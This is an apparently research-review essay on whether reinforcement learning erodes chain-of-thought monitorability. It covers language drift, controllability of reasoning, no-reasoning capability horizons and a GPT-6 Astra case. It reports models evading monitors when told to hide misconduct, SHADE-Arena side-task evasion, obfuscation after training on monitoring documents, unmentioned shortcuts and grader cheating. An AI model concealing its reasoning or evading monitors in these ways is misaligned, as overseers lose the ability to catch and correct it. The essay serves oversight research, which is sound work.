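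A language model judged whether each conclusion matched the answer. Its judgements seem fairly reliable, since three different judges all agreed in 89–94% of cases. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the inconsistency by adding misleading captions and reasoning to the training data. This improved accuracy under misleading captions, but the inconsistency still grew. Rewarding consistency directly restored it, but combining that reward with the misleading data made training unstable and risked a collapse into shortcuts.

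These results may not carry over to long mathematical or coding problems, because the visual questions often don't need written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of five other open models that had been trained with RL. In 23 of 25 comparisons, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, and in the other two it rose by more than five. If a model can answer without its reasoning, rewarding right answers does little to keep the reasoning consistent with the answers.

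A study of tiny models trained on puzzles suggests, however, that RL can tighten the connection between reasoning and answer when the answer depends on search. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the models wrote out possible moves and the opponent's replies before choosing a move. Over RL training, they proposed better moves and became more likely to choose the best one they had considered. Their reasoning had a fixed format, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary prose would drift.

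Shortcuts weaken that connection again, because a model that takes one no longer needs the full solution. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard RL can increase reward while the model still fails to mention many of the shortcuts it uses. So the effect of a longer run on oversight probably depends on whether the training tasks require the model to work through its reasoning.

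### Does the wording move away from where it started?

One direct way to track how RL changes a model's wording is to measure how probable its new text is under the model as it was before RL. This is usually measured by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each next token. If RL were steadily moving the text into a private language, its perplexity under the starting model should rise. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that during RL on problems with checkable answers, models increasingly wrote text with low perplexity under the starting model.

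This fits the idea that RL sharpens a model by concentrating it on a few of the ways it could already reason. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that checkpoints with more predictable output were usually more monitorable. On a set of medical questions, for example, the smaller model's monitorability correlated at −0.82 with the randomness of its output. Sharpening could therefore explain part of the early rise in monitorability. It would also explain why the rise stops, because a model can concentrate on its most successful patterns only until little variety remains.

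But average perplexity can miss the kind of drift seen in o3. Suppose a chain of thought has 5,000 tokens, and in ten places the model uses an odd word that is 1,000 times less likely than the plain one. The text's perplexity rises by only about 1.4%. If the rest of the text became slightly more predictable, that would cancel the rise. So although the perplexity result is good evidence against wholesale drift in those runs, it is only weak evidence about whether the models developed a small private vocabulary.

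### Less control over the reasoning

RL could also affect how well a model can deliberately disguise its reasoning. The evidence comes from CoT-Control, the set of tests behind OpenAI's measure of CoT controllability. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for similar instructions about its final outputs. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

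The researchers also tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open model trained with RL on mathematics. Its controllability fell more than tenfold over the training run. In four model families, controllability was also lower after reasoning training than before.

OpenAI, which collaborated on the work, presented low controllability as good news. Models mostly fail these tests, and real concealment would be harder because a model would have to keep its plan out of its reasoning while using that reasoning to carry it out. By this measure, more RL reduced the threat of deliberate concealment.

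The decline could have happened because OLMo became worse at following instructions of every kind, since RL on mathematics alone gives a model no reward for following unrelated instructions. Testing OLMo's control over its final answers at the same checkpoints would check this. If that control held up while control over the reasoning collapsed, RL would have affected the reasoning in particular. Chen and colleagues say the mechanism is still poorly understood.

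Low controllability also does not prevent unintended drift. A model that ignores instructions about its reasoning would probably also ignore a request to reason in plain English, so drift would be harder to correct with a prompt.

The test may also miss some kinds of concealment. One reader of the researchers' summary worried that a model could learn to steer its reasoning toward respectable excuses for a bad action without avoiding any particular word. The researchers expect this to be harder than avoiding a word. Another reader pointed to SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 0.8% of the time, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.6% of the time. Such tests are closer to the real threat, but a model may also fail them because it doesn't try to complete the side task.

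The OLMo result also does not establish a general rule about RL, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that RL can increase controllability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes whether higher controllability means lower monitorability in practice as an open question, but cites one study in which controllability predicted how much models obfuscated their reasoning after being trained on documents about monitoring.

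### How far one run can tell us about the next

Following a single run isolates the effect of RL better than comparing finished models does, because every checkpoint shares the same base model and pretraining. Any changes must come from the RL stage or from noise in the test. But the later part of a run, which matters most, covers a small range of compute. If attempts stay the same length, the second half of a run only doubles the total RL compute, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the step from o1 to o3 was a full order of magnitude.

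If monitorability fell by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in RL compute, it would drop by only 0.015 over the second half of a run, when compute doubles. That would be very hard to see in noisy tests. After a thousandfold increase, which is a year of growth at the early pace, the loss would be 0.15. A plateau within a run is therefore compatible with a slow decline that becomes serious over several generations, but it is evidence against a rapid collapse, at least at the scales tested.

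The open-model experiments were also far smaller. If each step of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* used 128 questions with 16 attempts each, 800 steps produced about 1.6 million attempts of at most 4,096 tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that is less than 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, or about a hundredth of even the lower estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

Between model generations, developers may change more than the length of the RL run, including the base model, the examples it imitates before RL, the training problems and the limit on reasoning length. The small-model experiments show that the last two alone can alter monitorability. A cleaner test would start several RL runs from the same base model, train them on the same mix of problems with, say, 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and compare their monitorability at equal reasoning length.

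## How much of the loss between model generations is due to RL?

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the two models, the company improved its pretraining, changed the architecture and did more RL, so comparing the finished models can't show which change caused the loss. No developer has published a breakdown, but the evidence suggests a rough split. RL, together with training on text written by other models, seems to have given Astra more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Better pretraining and some architectural changes seem to have let it do more without writing anything.

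### The drop from Sol to Astra

In OpenAI's system card for Astra, a monitor that read only the task and the chain of thought caught less misbehaviour than it had with earlier models. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs did better than before, so the loss is in the reasoning text.

Shorter reasoning explains part of the loss. Astra writes fewer reasoning tokens than Sol, which gives a monitor less to read, and its reasoning becomes more revealing when it thinks for longer. But we can't tell from this whether RL caused the loss, because a length penalty during RL would shorten the reasoning, and so would better pretraining if it let the model skip steps that earlier models wrote down.

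The loss also varied by test. On some tests, Astra's reasoning was still almost perfectly monitorable, or about as monitorable as Sol's. Mowshowitz observes that the decline came mostly from tests of destructive actions, SHADE-Arena and health questions, where the reasoning could incriminate the model. This might mean Astra leaves out such thoughts in particular. A simpler factor, Mowshowitz notes, is that some tasks need written reasoning and others don't.

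The change in controllability is much larger. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. These chains are of similar length, so Astra's brevity can't explain the increase. The comparison may understate the increase, because Astra can fit the reasoning for a harder problem into a thousand tokens.

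The rise began before Astra. The odds of complying (successes divided by failures) were about 11 times as high for Sol as for GPT-5.5, and about 8 times as high for Astra as for Sol. Something new in Astra therefore can't explain the first increase.

When OpenAI told Astra to hide misconduct, Astra sometimes evaded even the company's internal monitors. Monitors that saw its actions were generally harder to evade than those that read only its reasoning.

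### What Astra can do without written reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon at about 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems. It warned that some of these problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. The Institute also had limited time and could not complete its tests of how monitorable Astra is when working as an agent.

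*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside estimate, used a broader set of 37 benchmarks, including science questions, puzzles, coding and lookups. The researchers told Astra to give the answer as the first token of its reply and checked that it produced no hidden reasoning. They estimated that the horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

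This range is wide because there were too few long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and few of the others had tasks that would take a person hours. Fitting a curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, which the researchers did not believe. They therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

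When a reader asked what justified that assumption, the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would probably fail much longer ones without written reasoning. That is plausible, but the estimate depends on how many imaginary failures they add. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate is 43 minutes. If they leave out the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly vary, the estimate is 9 minutes, which is probably too low because this removes the tasks Astra does best.

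Comparing benchmark scores is more direct because it doesn't rely on the imaginary tasks. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. The researchers used different prompts for the two models and sampled GPT-5.5 more often, but they doubt that either difference matters much. So the improvement is probably real, even if its size in minutes is uncertain. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with an interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes.

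Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the bottom of Astra's range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 figure. If the UK figure is right, Astra is more than three years ahead of the forecast.

A horizon of half an hour doesn't mean that a model can reliably do half-hour tasks without writing. The curve that gave the 19-minute estimate is approximately

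success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

where t is the number of minutes a person would need. It gives Astra an 80% chance on a task of a minute and a half, and still a 34% chance on a task of an hour. Its unwritten reasoning is therefore much less dependable than the headline suggests, but it doesn't stop abruptly at the horizon either.

The researchers also gave Astra a list of counting numbers to read before it answered. With 500 numbers, its score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points from 77.1%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but the network performs computation at each token it reads, and it can apparently use some of that computation. Scores on some other benchmarks didn't change, and on one numerical test, ten tokens of counting numbers lowered the score by 14 points. But the mathematics result shows that text can help a model solve a problem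 without revealing how the model solved it. It also makes it more plausible that the repeated odd words in o3's reasoning served some purpose, although nobody has shown that they did.

### OpenAI's explanation

Tomek Korbak, who then worked at OpenAI, attributed Astra's drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct training pressure on the reasoning or changes to the architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI could rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less, although it remains the company's main bet for monitoring its models. As Constantin points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. He has since warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

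Even if the loss comes from greater intelligence, RL may have caused some or all of it, because RL is one of the ways OpenAI makes its models more intelligent. A model might need fewer written steps because pretraining taught it more or because RL gave it better strategies, and both would look like a capability gain.

OpenAI's November study of the model lifecycle separates the causes better. It examined pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data (training text written by other models). It used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability instead of a single score.

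The study found that a base model with lower perplexity (one that predicts text better) was more capable without written reasoning. Some architectural changes had the same effect. RL and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both capability without written reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies, but concludes that the results together suggest that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

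This is the best published evidence on the question. It doesn't support attributing the whole loss to RL, but it doesn't rule RL out as a cause either. RL reportedly *can* increase controllability, but some runs may lower it. Controllability is also only a proxy, and an increase in it need not reduce monitorability proportionally, because a model may be able to leave something out of its reasoning without ever doing so.

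RL's share of the loss may not be a single percentage. Suppose a monitor misses a bad action only if the model can plan it without writing and also keeps it out of what it does write. If these two conditions are independent and each has a 10% chance, the monitor misses 1% of bad actions. Now suppose better pretraining raises the first chance to 50%, and RL raises the second to 50% too. Either change alone would raise the miss rate to 5%, but both together would raise it to 25%. Of that 24-point increase, 4 points come from pretraining alone, 4 come from RL alone, and the other 16 appear only because both changed.

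OpenAI could measure such interactions by applying Astra's RL to Sol's base model and Sol's RL to Astra's. This would be extremely expensive for a frontier model, but the same experiment on smaller models could show whether the effects add up or multiply.

### Is better pretraining enough?

The case that pretraining contributes to the loss became stronger in December 2026. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the finished model's no-CoT capability. Developers work constantly to lower perplexity, so on this account they make their models harder to monitor even if they do nothing to the chain of thought itself. draganover asks all frontier labs to publish how the two measures relate, as OpenAI has done.

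The timing of OpenAI's progress fits this account. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The lines fall by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which implies a fall of about 0.09 in the seven months before Astra's release, more than in the previous three years. The forecast that Astra exceeded used data from 2019 to April 2026, nearly all of it from before the acceleration. If pretraining drives no-CoT capability, we would expect a forecast based on those years to be too low.

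OpenAI acknowledges that the perplexity figures come from a small sample, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that they may not correct for a change in the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the tokenizer change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the recent acceleration look sharper, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

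The bigger difficulty is that newer models not only have lower perplexity but also tend to have had more RL and better training examples. RL can't have caused the lower perplexity, but it could have caused some of the no-CoT capability attributed to pretraining on the basis of the correlation.

Comparing models with similar perplexity but different amounts of RL would help answer this question. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexity. Only GPT-5.5 was a reasoning model. If both had about the same horizon with reasoning switched off, RL could have added little to it. If GPT-5.5's horizon was much longer, training after pretraining would account for much of the difference. GPT-4o and o3, which also have the same loss, could be compared in the same way.

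draganover's argument is about a general tendency, and it doesn't require pretraining to explain all of Astra's improvement. The same post accepts that architectural changes can add to the effect, and gives Astra as an example.

### The role of recurrent depth

The change is recurrent depth, which means passing the same text through some of a network's layers more than once. In an ordinary Transformer with 100 layers, a result passes through at most 100 layers before the model writes the next token. If the developer makes a block of 20 layers run three times, the result can pass through 140. The model has the same number of parameters but can carry out a longer series of dependent steps before it has to write anything. This weakens the main reason for expecting a model to write out some of its reasoning on hard problems.

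Press reports that Astra used recurrent depth set off a debate about whether OpenAI had given up on monitoring. OpenAI replied that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that the effect on monitorability so far is minimal. This reply is compatible with the November study's finding that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, because the effect could be large in general but small at the level Astra uses.

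If extra depth did matter, it should help most on tasks that are a chain of dependent steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports these scores without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
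| Computing a hash by hand | 4% | 20% |
| Crossword clues | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The lookups are the clearest case, because each one needs the result of the last and Astra followed chains of ten without a mistake. The jump on ARC-AGI-2 also fits. But Astra still failed most of the hash and sudoku problems, which need many dependent steps too. The gain on science questions suggests that Astra also has more knowledge or recognises more solutions directly, which better pretraining could explain. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.5 and omits Sol, the model between them, so it can't show whether a change arrived with Sol or with Astra.

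Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. Monitorability has fallen more than the earlier trend would suggest, and as far as Mowshowitz can tell, nobody predicted a decline of this size. Mowshowitz estimates that Astra's general capability should have given it a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes, well below the UK Institute's figure of 30. Controllability has also risen as OpenAI has done more RL, even though the company's March research found that RL reduced it. So something besides capability must have changed. One possible cause is recurrent depth, and another is that pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning.

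The argument from the horizon depends heavily on which estimate of Astra's horizon is used. An estimate of 30 minutes is three to six times what Mowshowitz expected, but the lowest outside estimate, 8 minutes, is no higher than he expected. Forecasters' failure to predict the decline is also weak evidence for a hidden cause, since they did not know how quickly OpenAI's pretraining was improving.

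The reversal in controllability is harder to attribute to recurrent depth. Controllability had already risen between GPT-5.5 and Sol, so recurrent depth can't be the whole explanation if it was new in Astra. It is also unclear why extra depth would make a model better at reasoning in lowercase. The content of the later training is a more likely cause.

### Why would RL now increase control?

OpenAI's March research found that larger models controlled their reasoning better, while longer thinking and more training after pretraining reduced that control. The clearest evidence about RL came from OLMo, a small open model trained only on mathematics. By November, OpenAI reported that RL could increase control. Nobody has published a confirmed explanation. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was still trying to understand the increase and whether future runs could reverse it.

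The two results need not conflict. Unlike OLMo, frontier models train on a wide range of tasks, many of which reward them for following instructions exactly. A model that learns to follow such instructions in its answers may also follow them in its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. If so, the direction of the effect would depend on what the RL rewards. Control would rise with the share of instruction-following tasks, and a developer could scale up RL on mathematics alone without increasing control.

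Another possible cause is model-generated data. If the examples a model imitates include reasoning that follows instructions about its own form, the model will learn to do the same, perhaps before RL begins. A third possibility is that training accidentally graded the reasoning. Mowshowitz suggests this is one reason Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did until Astra caught up. OpenAI doesn't think direct pressure on the reasoning caused Astra's drop in monitorability, but its models could also have inherited habits from earlier ones.

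A small amount of any of these may be enough. In a research note for METR, Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on only 240 examples each. For each example, the model solved a problem in its usual way. Nishimura-Gasparian then edited the reasoning to obey an instruction, such as by deleting every comma or capitalizing every letter, and trained the model on the edited version.

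The test was CoT-Control, whose instructions mostly differ from those in the training data. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. One CoT-Control instruction closely resembled one from the training data, but leaving it out reduced the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. Compliance rose most for instructions to write in a given case, avoid certain words or add given sentences. Nishimura-Gasparian infers that the models already had some ability to control their reasoning and that the fine-tuning brought it out.

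The training sets contained between 100,000 and 300,000 tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 53 billion tokens that R1-Zero may have generated during RL. Total RL compute is therefore a poor guide to controllability, because a small amount of the right data can change it in a way that a long RL run on mathematics does not.

The experiment has limits as an explanation of Astra. It used imitation instead of RL, and it trained models directly on edited reasoning, which Nishimura-Gasparian considers unlikely at a frontier lab. The final rate of 8.8% is also far below Astra's 60.9%, and the note did not show that the models had become harder to monitor.

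Earlier OpenAI models provide better evidence about which stage of training is responsible. Nishimura-Gasparian reports that controllability rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 6.0% in GPT-5.1 and 15.4% in GPT-5.2. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the perplexity data, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. So controllability increased about sixfold while the quality of pretraining, as measured by perplexity, stayed nearly level. (These figures cover reasoning of all lengths, so they can't be joined to the series for GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra.)

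Mowshowitz points out that Astra's control also increased during its own training, and suspects that OpenAI is inadvertently training this ability. Changes within a run can't come from a different base model. Together with the GPT-5 series, this makes it likely that most of the increase in controllability comes from training after pretraining. This evidence doesn't show how much of that is due to RL and how much to model-generated examples. Pretraining data could also have played a part in the GPT-5 series, because a small number of documents about monitoring might change a model's behaviour without changing its perplexity.

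### Trends beyond one model

The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in pre-release tests of frontier models. In May 2026, it expected these properties to weaken unless developers intervened effectively. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

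A general decline makes it less likely that Astra is an isolated accident. It is weaker evidence that RL is responsible, because developers improved their pretraining and scaled up RL over the same period. Growth in RL compute had almost certainly slowed from its early pace by some point in 2026, yet some of these properties weakened faster than expected. If RL compute were the main cause, we would expect them to have weakened more slowly, unless the effect is delayed or RL has become much more efficient.

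Claude models show a less regular pattern. In the controllability figures that Mowshowitz compares with Astra's, Anthropic's Mythos models usually had more control than its Opus models, consistent with the finding that control rises with size. But Mythos 5.1 had less control than the earlier Mythos Preview with the default prompt. Control therefore doesn't always rise in newer models, and the sharp rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra may be due in large part to choices specific to OpenAI.

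### How little of this concerns readable language

Almost none of the results on Astra measure legibility. The no-CoT estimates cover work that produces no text. Controllability measures whether a model obeys an instruction about its text, and reasoning in lowercase or without commas is still readable. Monitorability scores can fall when readable text omits the decisive fact, as in some of Astra's health answers.

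The exceptions concern how compressed Astra's reasoning is. The UK Institute found some of its phrases unclear, and weaker models benefit less from reading it than from reading Sol's, although this is partly because Astra leaves out so many steps. Neither result shows that RL is the cause. The compression could come from a length penalty, from imitating an earlier model's terse notes, or from better pretraining that made the missing words unnecessary.

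So the loss between Sol and Astra is mostly a loss of information in text that people can still read. Drift could have made it worse, but keeping every word in plain English would not have prevented most of it. Better control might have helped with drift, since a controllable model should be more likely to reason plainly when asked. The results so far are discouraging, because Astra's monitorability did not improve when OpenAI prompted it to be more monitorable.

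## If RL learns more from each sample, does reasoning drift more or less?

As growth in RL compute slows, further progress depends more on how much a model learns from each attempt. Whether learning more per attempt makes reasoning drift faster or slower depends on what makes the learning more efficient.

### Three kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a model improves from each attempt. It is easily confused with compute efficiency, which is how much a model improves for each FLOP or hour of chip time, and with token efficiency, which is how few reasoning tokens the finished model needs to answer equally well.

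A developer can gain one of these without the others. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model scores every step of an attempt. Training with four attempts per problem then often matched or beat a standard method that used sixteen. That is a large gain in sample efficiency, but the scoring model has to run at every step, and the comparison does not fully count that extra computation. Software that keeps chips from sitting idle saves chip time, but the model learns no more from each attempt.

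Only token efficiency shortens the text directly. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. The two models differ in much more than their RL, so we can't attribute the saving to any one stage of training.

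### One bit for a million tokens

RL has a lot of room to become more sample-efficient. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares how much information a model can gain from pretraining and from RL. Late in pretraining, each token of text still gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model has to write a whole attempt to gain at most one bit.

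Take a programming task that needs a million tokens of output. If the model succeeds half the time, each result carries exactly one bit. A million tokens of pretraining text would carry about 3 million. The result carries even less when the model can nearly predict it. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and only 0.11 bits at 1.5%.

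Ord guesses that o3 used a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. For the shorter problems of the o1 period, he assumes at least 10,000 tokens per attempt. At one bit per attempt, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could have yielded at most 5.3 million bits, about as much information as 1.8 million tokens of pretraining text.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. That is probably why RL achieves so much with so little information.

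The reward reveals little about wording, which is what matters for drift. A one-bit reward for 10,000 tokens can't show which of them mattered. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, compares RL to evolution, which also preserves useless features. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* makes the related point that RL teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of the attempt's length. Longer attempts therefore contain more text that might be incidental, but the reward provides no more information for identifying it.

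### How a better method saves compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance rises with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the model's success rate on unseen problems after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is its success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the success rate approaches but never passes. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B is the steepness, with a higher B giving a faster rise around the midpoint.

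For the paper's main recipe, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted curve has a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.92. If the model starts at 20%, it reaches 40.5% after 2,542 GPU-hours and 55% after about 6,400. A method with half the midpoint and the same ceiling and steepness would reach 55% after about 3,200 GPU-hours.

A single improvement usually saves less than that. Khatri and colleagues compared two loss functions (the formulas that turn rewards into updates) and found that their curves had steepnesses of 2.01 and 1.77. With the other values held fixed, the steeper curve reaches 55% after about 6,100 GPU-hours, and the other after about 6,900.

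Other changes raise the ceiling but slow early progress. When the researchers let attempts run to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, the ceiling rose to 0.645, but the midpoint moved to 11,272 GPU-hours. On the same assumptions, reaching 55% would take more than three times as much compute. Only a developer with a large compute budget would accept this change and the longer reasoning that comes with it.

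The curve measures chip time, so we can't infer anything about drift from it alone. One of the largest gains in steepness came from a system that reduced the time chips spent waiting. If the model still trains on the same number of attempts, its language has as many chances to change as before.

### Larger models learn more from each problem

The best evidence on sample efficiency comes from a study of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and share one architecture. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained them on mathematics problems with the group-comparison method and fitted

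log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, D is the amount of training data and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level. The learning efficiency k(N) rises with size towards a limit, K_max, and N₀ is the size at which it reaches half that limit. With k = 0.05, cutting the error rate by a fifth takes about 87 times as much data. With k = 0.1, it takes about 9 times as much. (These values are only for illustration.)

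Larger models learned more from the same data throughout the range, though the gains flattened beyond 32 billion parameters. For the same compute, however, the 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed the 72-billion one, because each of its updates took less compute and it could make more of them. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models closely, so the pattern isn't unique to Qwen.

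Greater sample efficiency did not shorten the reasoning. In the 2025 version of the study, Tan and colleagues report that larger models generally wrote longer responses as RL went on, except for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### How fast is RL becoming more efficient?

There is no reliable yearly figure for efficiency gains in RL alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that, across all stages of training together, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. It explains that developers publish too little about compute after pretraining to work out a separate trend. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, also for AI training in general.

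RL has probably improved considerably since o1 and o3, and Epoch AI expects that much of the improvement came from better and more varied tasks. If so, much of the gain in sample efficiency didn't require a change to the update rule, and its effect on the language of the reasoning depends on which tasks developers added. For instance, training on instruction-following tasks made small models easier to monitor.

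### Drift per unit of skill

To compare methods, we need to know how much a model's language changes for a given gain in ability:

drift per unit of skill = change in language per update / gain in skill per update

A more sample-efficient method increases the second quantity. It lowers the ratio only if the first grows more slowly.

Suppose 100 updates add one point of accuracy and raise the odds of an unusual shorthand by 4%. A new method adds four points in 100 updates. If it takes larger steps in the same direction, the odds of the shorthand rise by about 17%, as they would have over 400 of the old updates, and drift per point stays the same. If the new method gets its extra accuracy by rewarding only the tokens that helped, the result depends on whether the shorthand helps. Useless shorthand no longer gets rewarded for appearing in good attempts and may stop spreading, while useful shorthand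 gets more of the credit and could spread faster.

The less sample-efficient method could even do less harm for the same capability. A commenter on *We need to RL less*, a forum post about models that cheat to satisfy their graders, imagines a very hard task that adds ten times as much capability as an easier one but a hundred times as much misalignment. Ten of the easier tasks would then add the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. The commenter does not know whether the real numbers are like this, and nobody has measured them for drift either. But developers favour hard tasks, which a model typically fails on one try and passes at least once in 64, so the comparison would be worth making.

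### Reusing attempts

Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so a developer can save compute by training on each one more than once. *ReFlow* (2026), a training system that stores and reuses attempts, processed up to 2.06 times as much as competing systems in the same time, with comparable or better model performance. This shows that reuse can save compute without hurting ability, but it doesn't directly show how reuse affects the model's language.

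Useful habits should spread about as far per unit of skill as before, since the same updates produce both. But if a useless habit happens to do well in one batch, four updates on that batch reinforce the same accident four times. If each update adds one unit of random drift, 10,000 updates on fresh batches add up to about √10,000 = 100 units. With four updates per batch, there are only 2,500 independent batches, and the total doubles to about 4 × √2,500 = 200 units. Limits on how far one batch can move the model would reduce this increase. Random drift is probably small in large runs anyway, so doubling it may not matter much.

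Reuse also means that the model learns from text written by an older version of itself. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, compared four updates per batch with one. After five hours of training, four updates gave higher scores in nine of ten tests. Training on a model's current output, called on-policy training, tends to keep the model closer to its starting point, so reusing older attempts might let it drift further. However, these tests measured accuracy, not wording.

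Repeating problems is safer than repeating attempts, because the model writes new attempts each time it sees a problem. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found no significant drop in performance when the model saw each problem up to 25 times. At 100 repetitions it began to overfit, meaning it did worse on new problems.

### Finer feedback

Feedback on individual steps or tokens addresses Ord's problem most directly, and researchers have tested its effect on reasoning text more than that of any other method here.

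Hübotter and colleagues use a model as its own teacher. The model first attempts a task. It then reads feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the original attempt. The update follows the difference:

advantage of a token = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

In the paper's example, the model is asked to return all numbers from 1 to n, then gets feedback not to include n. Suppose the model gave the token that wrongly extends the range a probability of 0.6 before the feedback and 0.15 after it. That token's advantage is ln(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4. A token whose probability stays the same gets an advantage of zero, whereas the basic method would penalise every token in the failed attempt.

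On programming problems, this method matched group comparison's final accuracy of 41.2% with a quarter of the attempts, and eventually reached 48.8%. It did worse than group comparison on one very small model but gained more on larger models, which are better at recognising their own mistakes. On science questions and tool use, its responses were less than a third as long on average. For one chemistry question, group comparison produced a response of 5,549 tokens, with 25 uses of "Wait" and a remark about going in circles. The new method produced 764 tokens of orderly prose and the right answer. In this case, the method that learned more from each sample also used fewer tokens and produced more readable text.

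The same method had the opposite result in mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's reasoning got shorter, but its score on AIME problems fell by about 40%, while ordinary RL raised the score slightly. This seems to happen because the teacher is given the solution. When the researchers showed the model a full solution, its average response shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from about 183 per response to 9. A student that copies this style stops expressing doubt, even though it does not have the solution and still needs to catch its own errors.

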